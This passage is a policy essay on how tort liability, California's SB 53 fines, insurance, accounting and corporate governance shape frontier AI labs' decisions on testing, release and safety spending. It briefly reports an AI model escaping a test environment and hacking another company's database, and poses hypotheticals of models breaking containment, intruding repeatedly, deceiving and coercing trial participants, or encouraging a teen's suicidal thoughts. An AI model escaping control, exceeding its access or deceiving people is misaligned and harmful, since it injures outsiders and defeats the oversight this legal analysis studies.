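# How legal liability would change a frontier AI lab's decisions on training, release and safety spending

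## What can a frontier lab be made to pay for, and how could that change its conduct?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A lab can owe money to people it harms, and its liability regime is the set of rules that determine who pays for a harm, how much they pay, what must be proved and what insurance applies. In the United States, most of those rules come from tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, lists three purposes for tort law: compensating victims, deterring harmful conduct and punishing it. Deterrence is the purpose that bears on a lab's conduct, because a company that expects to pay for the damage its models do has a financial reason to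 prevent it.

Tort law covers AI without new legislation. Judges built most of it case by case, and it requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a lab can owe damages to a stranger who has never used its model. However, each of the fifty states has its own tort law, and the paper suggests that states could diverge over the misuse of AI as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

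### How a claim runs

A civil suit begins when the injured party, the plaintiff, files a complaint. In it, the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court for a remedy, usually money. Plaintiffs can bring tort claims in state court, or in federal court if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The stages of a federal suit are typical.

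The defendant generally has 21 days to answer. Before answering, it can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case immediately. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, these motions typically argue that the court lacks jurisdiction, that the plaintiff served the papers wrongly or has no real connection to the harm, or that the complaint describes nothing the law provides a remedy for. A lab would use that last ground to argue, for instance, that it owed no duty to the victim of a crime committed by one of its users.

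If the case survives, discovery follows. Each side must hand over relevant records, and witnesses answer the other side's questions under oath. A lab's records could include test results, internal messages about a release date and drafts of a risk assessment. The public may never see them, because records exchanged in discovery do not automatically become part of the trial record. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, arguing that the judge can rule without a trial because no factual dispute needs a jury.

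At trial the plaintiff must show that her account is more likely true than not, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal case. The jury decides whether the defendant is liable and sets the damages. The loser can appeal, and the appeals court works from the trial record.

Few claims reach trial. Most end with a judge's order or a settlement, in which the defendant typically pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the case. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* attributes this to the expense and delay of trial, which also lead judges to press the parties to settle. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort suit often takes years, and sometimes decades, to reach final judgment. A settlement also lets a company keep the terms, and often the evidence, out of public view.

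Settlements slow the development of the law, since a case that settles early may leave no ruling for later courts to follow. Legal rules still affect settlements, because each side decides what to offer or accept based on what a jury might do. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that a heavier burden of proof adds cost and uncertainty for a plaintiff, lowers the settlement she can expect and may stop her from suing.

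### What the plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury in a reasonably direct and foreseeable way. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an AI example in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages property on millions of machines.

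Ramakrishnan calls ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Its weakness is that courts rely on industry standards and custom to decide what counts as reasonable, so a lab that skips a test its competitors run risks liability, while a lab that does what everyone does is fairly safe. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that a lab that completed all the standard tests before release would probably not be liable if someone then bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to run a huge internet scam, even if the lab's engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares the lab to a driver. After a collision, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

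Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Weil's examples are a neighbour who keeps a tiger and a contractor who blasts with dynamite, who must both pay for injuries however careful they were. Under this rule, an AI lab that took every known precaution would still pay if its model broke out of a test environment and disabled a hospital's network. Courts reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. To decide what qualifies, they weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, the activity's social value and how common it is. Weil wants frontier AI to qualify. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it conceivably could, but point out that courts are reluctant to add new activities and usually decline to apply the rule to dangerous objects after a sale.

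Under products liability, the maker or seller of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes. The obvious AI case is a chatbot whose design leads it to encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts, and families have already sued Character.AI and OpenAI alleging this kind of harm. The Congressional Research Service treats products liability as a form of strict liability, while van der Merwe and colleagues consider it a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies from state to state. It is also uncertain whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly settled the point, and he adds that much would remain uncovered even if software counted as a product. Products liability depends on a sale or commercial distribution, so it does not cover internal deployment, meaning a lab's use of a model inside the company, or harm done with stolen model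 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also excludes many free public releases.

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover her loss. Courts add punitive damages only for especially bad conduct, to punish and deter it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives and coerces people into taking part. One hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Weil would award that amount as punitive damages, which comes to $20 million for each injured participant and 200 times the compensatory award. He concedes that present doctrine is an obstacle, since it requires malice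 or recklessness and courts dislike punitive awards that are large multiples of compensatory damages.

### Fines are a separate debt

Besides paying damages to victims, a lab can owe fines to the state, even when no one has been harmed. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, allows such fines against developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, breaks its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a prohibited false or misleading statement about its risks. Only the state's Attorney General can recover the penalty.

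The maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company it covers. An amendment cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set penalties at up to 10 percent of the cost of computing power for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

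SB 53's capped penalty applies to failures of disclosure, reporting and compliance. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the cap as a limit on penalties for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but those figures come from the act's definition of catastrophic risk. A lab whose model caused such a disaster would owe nothing under this provision if it had followed its framework and made its reports. It could still owe damages, which SB 53 does not cap, because the act leaves existing rights and remedies intact.

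Judges often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. A lab that departed from its published framework could therefore pay a $1 million fine to the state, and victims suing for damages could use the same departure to prove their case. Courts have not settled whether a breach of SB 53 would count as evidence of negligence.

### From a harm to a changed decision

For any of this to alter what a lab does, five things have to happen:

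1. A harm occurs, or someone foresees it.
2. A claim over that harm is likely to succeed.
3. The claim costs the company money or standing.
4. The cost reaches the people who decide.
5. Those people change a decision on training, testing, records, release or safety spending.

In another case from van der Merwe and colleagues, a company releases a system without carefully checking how criminals might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The victims must first discover that an AI model was involved. Often they will not, just as someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn what tools the thief used. If they do trace the worm to the model, they must persuade a court that the misuse was foreseeable, and the labs' own public warnings about misuse would help them. If the company settles, the payment might come out of the budget of the executive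 who approved the release, or the legal department might absorb it as a cost of doing business. Even if it comes out of her budget, the executive can respond by paying for better safeguards or by telling staff to put fewer worries in writing.

The second link can fail even when the harm is clear. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's online database, which Ramakrishnan cites as a sign of where the risks are heading. He separately considers a hypothetical model that repeatedly enters a company's database and destroys nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. He concludes that tort law currently gives that company no redress, because negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A lab that knew this would have too little to fear from such intrusions,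 given what they cost others.

All five links can operate without a court judgment. A lab's lawyers can foresee a harm, estimate the likely claim and advise a delay without anyone outside the company knowing. Weil's argument depends entirely on the expectation of liability shaping decisions, whether or not courts ever award the damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that the threat of long litigation can change a company's behavior by itself. Evidence that such threats have changed frontier labs' behavior is thin. Ramakrishnan writes that much of the industry takes some serious risks seriously "perhaps partly because of its exposure to tort liability", and gives Anthropic's delayed release of a model with strong hacking abilities as an example of such caution. The hedge is warranted because Anthropic could have had reputational or security reasons for the same decision.

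An insurance requirement would make liability affect a lab's decisions more directly. If a lab had to be insured before deploying a model, an insurer, rather than the lab, would estimate whether future plaintiffs might win, then set a premium, impose conditions or refuse cover. Weil favours such a rule because it brings in a more cautious decision-maker. Under his version, a lab could deploy only if it found an affordable policy or investors willing to fund its own reserve. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would choose the right safeguards, citing cyber insurance, where insurers lacked good data on attacks and did little to reduce their customers' exposure to them.

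### How much weight tort law can bear

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law as a supplement to regulation. Courts can judge each case on its facts, while regulators struggle to keep their rules current, and an industry may find many courts harder to capture than one agency. Liability also gives labs a second reason to obey existing safety rules. But if forced to choose, they would probably choose regulation, because victims will struggle to prove causation, a lab cannot pay for a harm larger than its assets, and harms such as election interference leave no one with an ordinary injury to sue over. They also worry that if liability is the only check, the companies that move fastest may be those that most underestimate their own risks.

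Weil replied that liability should be the centre of AI governance. Labs impose risks on outsiders who get no say and no payment, and he thinks the direct remedy is to make the labs bear the cost. A tax does this well for greenhouse gases, because a ton of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whoever emits it. Nobody can put a comparable price on a training run in advance, but a court can examine a particular failure afterwards. He also argues that regulators can only require precautions that someone has already invented, while a lab that must pay for every harm has a reason to look for new ones. He answers the objection about very large harms by proposing punitive damages for near misses, as in the clinical trial. He accepts that this fails if near misses are rare, and that tort law cannot deal with election interference or with a lab whose release merely pushes its rivals to hurry.

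The two sides are partly discussing different laws. Van der Merwe and colleagues mostly assess the tort system as courts run it now, with some amendments. Weil defends a system that a legislature would have to write, with strict liability, wider punitive damages and compulsory insurance, and he says judge-made law may come too slowly. He describes his insurance rule as a bit of a hybrid with regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues' more modest view is the safer guide to what labs face today, because the instruments Weil relies on most are largely not in force.

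In 2024 Ramakrishnan and his co-authors warned that a company might avoid investigating its models' dangers for fear of creating evidence against itself. They suggested that legislatures could address this by requiring the investigation or by adopting strict liability for some risks. Ramakrishnan has since become more pessimistic, and in a 2026 article he argues that any form of compensatory liability, including strict liability, tends to discourage companies from investigating, and that changes to the liability rules are unlikely to solve the problem adequately. He wants independent parties to have the legal power to check, before harm occurs, that labs are looking for the risks.

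## How does an expected judgment become a safety budget?

A company that cares only about profit will compare the price of a precaution with the legal costs it avoids. Expected liability is the chance of a harm, times the chance of having to pay for it, times the payment. If another dollar of testing cuts expected liability by three dollars, a lab gains by spending it. Early tests tend to catch the most common failures, so each further dollar usually saves less. The lab stops when another dollar of testing would save only a dollar of expected liability, because past that point it is cheaper to pay the victims than to keep testing.

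Suppose a lab spends *x* on safety and expects *h(x)* injuries, a number that falls as *x* rises. A share *q* of the victims recover money, and those who do receive *D* on average. The lab's total cost is *x + qD·h(x)*, which is lowest where spending one more dollar on safety reduces *qD·h(x)* by one dollar. If each injury costs society *H*, the best level of spending for society minimises *x + H·h(x)*. The lab will choose that level only if *qD*, its average payment per injury, equals *H*.

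### The Hand formula and efficient care

Judges make a similar comparison when they decide whether someone was careless. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, hit a tanker and sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner should have kept a worker on the barge. He weighed the burden of that precaution, *B*, against the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the resulting loss, *L*. Under the Hand formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P × L*. Suppose a lab skips a $1 million test that would have removed a 1 percent chance of a $500 million accident. *P × L* is $5 million, which is more than the test would have cost, so the lab is negligent.

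To apply the formula, a court must estimate all three quantities, including the chance of an accident that may never have happened before. *L* is the whole loss, whereas a company setting its budget counts only the part it expects to pay.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when these two calculations lead to the same spending. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) defines efficient care as the level that minimizes the cost of precautions plus expected harm, and shows that either liability rule can produce it. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm, so its costs match society's. Under negligence, the court sets the standard of care at the efficient level, and the company meets it because falling short would cost more.

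Shavell's result assumes that the company knows how its spending changes the risk and cares only about its average profit. It also assumes that victims can do nothing to prevent the accident, and that they all sue, at no cost, and recover their full loss from a company that has enough money to pay. Under negligence, the court must also know the efficient level of care and be able to observe what the company did. Frontier labs may not meet the first assumption. Ramakrishnan notes that the most effective ways of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities may become evident only after release, so a lab may not know how much risk a given test removes.

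### A precaution that prevents 40 injuries

A lab's incentive to prevent harm can fall far below society's. In an invented example, a precaution costs $20 million a year and prevents 40 injuries, each a $10 million loss to society. One victim in ten recovers money, and the average payment is $5 million. Without the precaution, the lab would expect to pay four victims a total of $20 million, or five cents per dollar of harm. The precaution would save the lab exactly what it costs, so the lab is financially indifferent to it, although it would prevent $400 million in harm.

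The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change | Lab's saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $0 |
| One victim in twenty recovers | $10 million | −$10 million |
| One victim in five recovers | $40 million | +$20 million |
| Average payment is $2.5 million | $10 million | −$10 million |
| Average payment is $10 million | $40 million | +$20 million |
| Lab pays five years later | $12.4 million | −$7.6 million |
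| Insurer pays 80 percent, at a fixed premium | $4 million | −$16 million |

The share of victims who recover damages depends partly on what they have to prove. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, the plaintiff should be able to reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. That would raise the share, which would make the precaution more valuable to the lab.

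Larger payments can make up for missing claims. For the lab to save the full $400 million, each of the four successful plaintiffs would have to receive $100 million, ten times her loss. Economists use this reasoning to justify punitive damages when most victims recover nothing.

Delay matters because the lab buys the precaution now and pays damages later. The table uses a discount rate of 10 percent a year, so $1.10 due in a year counts the same as $1 today. If the $20 million were due in ten years, it would count as $7.7 million today. The gap narrows if a court adds interest to the award.

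Insurance can weaken the incentive further. If the premium is the same whatever the lab does, the insurer gets most of the benefit of the precaution, so the lab has less reason to take it. This problem is called moral hazard. An insurer that checked for the precaution and cut the premium by $16 million would restore the full incentive. Even then, insurance works only if there is liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) criticised the suggestion, in a California working group's draft report, that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose.

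These reductions multiply. If one victim in twenty recovers $2.5 million, five years late, and an insurer pays 80 percent of it, the precaution saves the lab about $0.6 million.

Other costs of a lawsuit strengthen the lab's incentive to take precautions. If eight of the 40 victims sue and each case costs $1 million to defend, the lab's saving in the original example rises from $20 million to $28 million. Bad publicity may matter more than damages or legal fees. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who reports that several empirical studies found that the risk of reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. A lab that expects a trial to drive away customers might buy the precaution even if the expected damages are small.

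### Passing the bill to customers

A lab may also recover its liability costs through its prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider and the agencies all maximise profit. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over an access fee. Each agency decides whether to add its own safety training, and the agencies then compete for customers.

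An agency's cost per unit sold is *a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β*. Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits the agency's task less well than the agency's own data. The term *a* covers costs that safety training cannot remove. The remaining accident costs shrink as training data accumulates, with *b* setting their size and *β* affecting how fast they shrink.

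Each agency adds safety data until the next unit saves no more than it costs. If the provider has not already supplied enough, this brings the total amount of safety data to *(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))*, where *λ* is the price of a unit of data and *A* measures how much an agency's profit falls when its costs rise. Higher damages raise *b*. If *β* is 1, doubling *b* raises that total by about 41 percent, so safety spending grows more slowly than liability.

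In the basic version, only the agencies pay for accidents. The provider still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because the agencies keep part of the gain.

Tsoy then makes the provider liable too. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fee to match. For example, if an agency expects $1 million in accident costs and the law shifts $400,000 of that to the provider, the provider charges the agency $400,000 more. Safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same.

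New liability has two opposing effects on safety investment. It makes safety training more valuable, because each accident prevented would have cost the company more. But it also makes each sale less profitable, because some accidents will happen however much training the companies do. The margin is the most any customer would pay minus the costs that training cannot reduce. If new liability raises *b* by half but cuts this margin by more than a third, safety investment falls. It falls because companies sell less, so safety training prevents fewer accidents and is worth less to them. Tsoy instead attributes the fall to lower profits limiting what companies can invest, but the model contains no limit on borrowing.

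The fee result fits a lab that sells to businesses and can negotiate their safety measures as part of the deal, which Tsoy assumes in this version. It applies less well when a chatbot harms the lab's own users, since no other company is involved. It also fails when the harm falls on a stranger whose loss neither the lab nor its customers were paying for, because making the lab pay for that loss creates new liability. Tsoy's results are theoretical, concern everyday errors rather than catastrophes, and assume that the competing companies are alike and that AI drives none of them out of the market.

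### Why spending may stop at the standard

So far the lab has paid for accidents however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it owes nothing if it met the standard of care. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab chooses between five levels of safety spending and that every victim recovers her full $10 million loss.

| Safety spending | Injuries a year | Victims' losses | Spending plus losses |
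|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| $20 million | 60 | $600 million | $620 million |
| $50 million | 30 | $300 million | $350 million |
| $100 million | 20 | $200 million | $300 million |
| $150 million | 17 | $170 million | $320 million |

Under strict liability, the lab pays the full amount in the last column. It spends $100 million on safety and pays $200 million to the remaining 20 victims. Under negligence, with the standard set at $100 million, it spends the same amount on safety and pays the victims nothing. A lab that spent only $50 million would owe $300 million in damages, so it has a strong reason to raise its spending to the standard.

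Under negligence, a lab that meets the court's standard of care has no legal reason to spend more on safety. If a court follows industry custom and sets the standard at $50 million, the lab stops there, although another $50 million would spare victims $100 million in losses. The same problem affects new safety tools. Suppose someone invents a $10 million monitoring system that would prevent ten of the 20 injuries that remain after $100 million of safety spending. Using it would save the lab $100 million in damages under strict liability, but nothing under negligence until courts came to expect the system. This is why Weil argues that strict liability rewards the search for better precautions. Strict liability also makes the lab pay for injuries that care cannot prevent, which affects whether it should train or release a model at all.

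The jump can be useful when few victims recover damages. Suppose again that one victim in ten recovers $5 million. The lab expects to pay $50 million in damages if it spends nothing on safety, and $30 million if it buys the $20 million precaution. Under strict liability, the total is $50 million either way, so the lab is indifferent. If courts treat the precaution as the standard of care, buying it eliminates the expected damages and saves the lab $30 million overall. A standard that required $100 million of precautions would fail, because the lab would rather pay the $50 million in damages.

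Even the $30 million gain depends on a careless lab paying for every injury. A plaintiff has to show that the carelessness caused her injury, and 60 of the 100 injuries would have happened with the precaution in place. If courts could identify those 60, buying the precaution would save the lab only $20 million in damages, and the lab would again be indifferent between buying it and not.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence for a different reason. A lab captures only part of the benefit its models bring to other people, so making it pay for all the harm could lead it to hold back useful services. In his example, a developer decides how freely a model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it may make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if its decision to provide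 the information was unjustified.

Shavell's answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, is to keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block each risky answer. He thinks only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would help, and that a legislature is unlikely to create one. His argument is strongest for everyday information of this kind, where a refusal clearly leaves users worse off.

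### When the lab has to guess the standard

In practice, a lab has to guess what a jury will consider reasonable. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, jurors must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The instruction does not mention the Hand formula or any weighing of costs.

Uncertainty about how a court will rule can make a lab spend too much on safety. Suppose that, in the last table with full compensation, the lab is sure to lose in court if it spends $50 million or less, has a 50 percent chance of losing at $100 million, and has a 10 percent chance at $150 million. Its expected bill, including safety spending, is $200 million at the $100 million level and $167 million at the $150 million level. It therefore spends the extra $50 million, which prevents only $30 million of harm. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy,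 a legal blog, says companies may worry that jurors will side with an injured person against a large corporation and call even the best possible design unreasonable.

Uncertainty can also make a lab spend too little. Suppose the lab has a 25 percent chance of losing each case however careful it was. Its expected total cost, including safety spending, is $125 million if it spends $50 million on safety and $150 million if it spends $100 million, so it chooses the lower level. This has the same effect as strict liability for a quarter of the damages. The lab loses part of its incentive to spend on safety because care makes no difference to the verdict, and it would spend more if extra care improved its chances in court.

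### Are juries fit for the job?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks the tort system handles this task badly. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he complains of "casino dynamics" in which only a lucky few win large settlements. He also writes that lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care applies to software developers. In a comment on Hyperdimensional, he calls it "wishful thinking" to assume that negligence will work for AI, and objects to leaving highly technical decisions to "random judges and juries". He expects lawyers to stretch any rule written for catastrophes to cover a huge range of normal activities.

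Ball also worries that liability could harm innovation. He points out that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media all developed with some protection from liability. These examples don't show how much the protection contributed, since lawmakers may protect technologies they already expect to be valuable.

Unpredictable awards weaken incentives less than the casino comparison suggests. A lab that cares only about its average profit will budget the same amount for a certain $5 million payment as for a 10 percent chance of paying $50 million. The incentive weakens when a jury cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one, so Ball's doubts about technical competence are the more serious part of his objection.

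Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, replies that judges and juries have long balanced consumer safety against support for a new industry. Courts adapted tort law to the internet without having to replace it, and Lior sees no evidence that AI will be different. The internet is a mixed precedent, though, because Congress passed Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. Ramakrishnan answers more specifically that judges can keep weak or harmful claims away from juries by ruling early that the developer owed no duty, or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. He thinks judges may need to do this often in cases about widely useful AI abilities.

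Tort law can also apply different rules to different uses of AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that a single approach would usually be unworkable, and that negligence, products liability, strict liability and new legislation could each suit different settings. They accept part of the complaint that tort law is blunt, but treat it as a reason to refine the law.

A reader commenting on Ball's essay raises the problem of bystanders. Ball would like AI companies and their customers to divide many risks by contract, but a stranger injured by a careless lab has no contract with it. Either the lab or the stranger must bear the loss, and leaving it with the stranger is also a policy choice. The reader argues that the lab should pay, since it can invest in making its product safer and the stranger cannot. Heavy legal costs also make it harder for the victim to sue, so they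 do not settle the matter in the lab's favour.

Ball considers the status quo the riskiest course for AI developers, since courts could impose broad liability without any new law. One compromise he suggests is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets a stated standard. In the five-level example, a dependable safe harbour at $100 million would lead the lab to spend that much without having to guess what a jury might think, but one at $50 million would lead it to stop there. The result would depend on who wrote the standard, and one of Ball's suggestions is to let the companies write it themselves.

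## Who carries the cost of a claim to the people who decide?

Different people in a lab pay the damages and set the safety budget, but calculations like these treat the lab as one person who does both. The manager who wants to release a model this week may have left by the time a court awards damages, and the money may come out of a budget she never ran. For a claim to affect her decision, someone has to tell her what it would cost, and she needs a reason to listen.

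| Who acts | What they can stop or demand | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| General counsel | More tests, a delay, a narrower release | Very little, since legal advice is usually confidential |
| Board of directors | Regular safety reports, a delay, a new chief executive | Court papers, if shareholders sue |
| Finance staff and auditors | A charge against profit for a probable loss | The published accounts |
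| Investors | A lower share price, answers, sometimes a vote | The prospectus and the share price |
| Business customers | A promise to cover their legal costs | Standard contract terms |
| Users, staff and recruits | They can leave or refuse to join | Resignations and press reports |

An insurer could also intervene, if the lab needed cover before a release.

### The general counsel

A lab's general counsel, its chief lawyer, may help review a model before release, but the chief executive can usually overrule her. Ramakrishnan argues that the liability rule affects how much weight her advice carries when the risk is a disaster large enough to bankrupt the lab. Under negligence, she can tell leaders that following or exceeding best practice on testing and safeguards might save the company, because a jury could find that it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, he writes, "no such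 argument is available". Lawyers and compliance staff would then have less influence, and more decisions would fall to businesspeople and programmers, who might be less sensitive to the risks.

His own figures can be used to check this. He imagines a lab with $5 billion in assets that can adopt one of three safety regimes and whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. Since the lab cannot lose more than it owns, its expected loss is the chance of catastrophe times $5 billion.

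| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Lab's expected loss | Cost plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the basic regime is cheapest, so the general counsel has no financial case for anything better. Under negligence she has one, provided a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care. The lab would then spend $50 million and owe nothing after a catastrophe, which is less than the $60 million cost of keeping the basic regime. But if a court would accept only the comprehensive regime, the lab would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million cost. A lab that cared only about money would keep the basic regime and risk being held liable, even though the comprehensive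 one would cut society's expected loss from $2 billion to $200 million. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the lab a significant incentive to adopt either of the better regimes, but on these numbers the incentive is large enough to justify only the advanced one.

Ramakrishnan's contrast between the two rules is too sharp for harms the lab could afford to pay for. Under strict liability, the general counsel can still point out that every injury the lab prevents saves it a payment, as in the five-level example. She can also warn about punitive damages. When Ramakrishnan discusses companies' reluctance to investigate risks, he notes that evidence of bad conduct would raise a company's bill even under strict liability, because it would open the way to punitive damages and encourage juries to award more for pain and suffering. A lawyer could use that point to argue for more testing or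 for keeping fewer records.

Court filings offer some evidence that good practice helps AI developers defend themselves against lawsuits. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior, and found none. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and pointed to its published safety scorecard. A general counsel who wants a bigger testing budget can show that answer to her chief executive.

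Such advice may count for little against a deadline. In the same lawsuit, Raine's family alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward GPT-4o's launch to beat Google's Gemini by one day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week and personally overruled staff who wanted more time. In another case, the plaintiff alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. OpenAI disputes that its testing was inadequate, and these claims remain unproven. If they are true, the threat of a negligence suit did not protect the staff who asked for more time. Those staff worked on safety, which makes it harder to assume that technical people care less about risk than lawyers do. No frontier lab has operated under a general rule of strict liability, so nobody can say whether those staff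 would have fared worse under one.

### The board

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. Under the *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 case, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders who suspect a failure can demand internal records and sue the directors on the company's behalf. They have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing poor judgment, and most of these suits fail. Any damages go to the company, not to the people who were injured.

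Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let such a suit proceed because the shareholder had alleged that Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Model safety is arguably as central to a frontier lab as food safety is to an ice-cream company, so a lab's directors have a personal reason to ask for regular reports on it. In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that senior officers also have an oversight duty, which gives a general counsel or a head of safety a reason to pass serious warnings upward.

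The duty does more to inform directors than to change their decisions. A board that hears about a risk, discusses it and approves the release in good faith has probably met its obligations, even if the decision turns out badly.

Anthropic's directors also have some freedom to put safety ahead of profit, because the company is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that it must weigh what shareholders want against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's lasting good. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce that balance, because Delaware gives the right only to shareholders with a large enough stake. The duty still makes it safer for directors to delay a profitable release, which they could do even if no lawsuit were in prospect.

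Anthropic's shareholders would struggle to vote out a board that ignored their worries. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in his newsletter, thezvi, that the founders will together control a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is to elect most of the directors, although the founders and employees can together overrule it. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Anthropic warns investors that its structure may make directors and managers hard to replace, according to *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026).

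### The accounts

A lawsuit can reduce a company's reported profit long before the company pays anything. Under US accounting rules, a company must record a loss once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes the case in a note to its accounts but doesn't deduct the loss from profit. If the chance of a loss is remote, the company generally doesn't record or disclose it. The company's lawyers judge the odds, and its auditors check the result.

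Accounting for lawsuits works very differently from an expected-liability calculation. Suppose a lab faces a suit that has an 80 percent chance of costing it $100 million. It would normally record the full $100 million. If the chance were 30 percent, it would record nothing, although the expected cost would still be $30 million. A 1 percent chance of a $500 million accident next year would also go unrecorded, because the accident has not happened. Executives therefore have to notice past harms in the accounts, but they learn almost nothing there about the risks of the model they are about to release. Companies also have a reason to avoid naming a figure, since plaintiffs could treat it as an opening offer.

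Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors who alleged that it had used pirated books to train its models. Some of that was to come from Anthropic's own funds, according to Semafor. The sum is about a third of the company's 2025 revenue, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* puts at $4.59 billion. Before the settlement, Anthropic's lawyers had told the court that the damages could be "potentially business-threatening", according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. By June 2026, $1.5 billion was only about 1 percent of the company's cash and short-term investments, based on figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

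A charge like this may still not affect the people who build models unless the finance department deducts it from their budget or their leaders' bonuses.

### Investors and the prospectus

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it must file an S-1, which describes its business and the main risks to the investment. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

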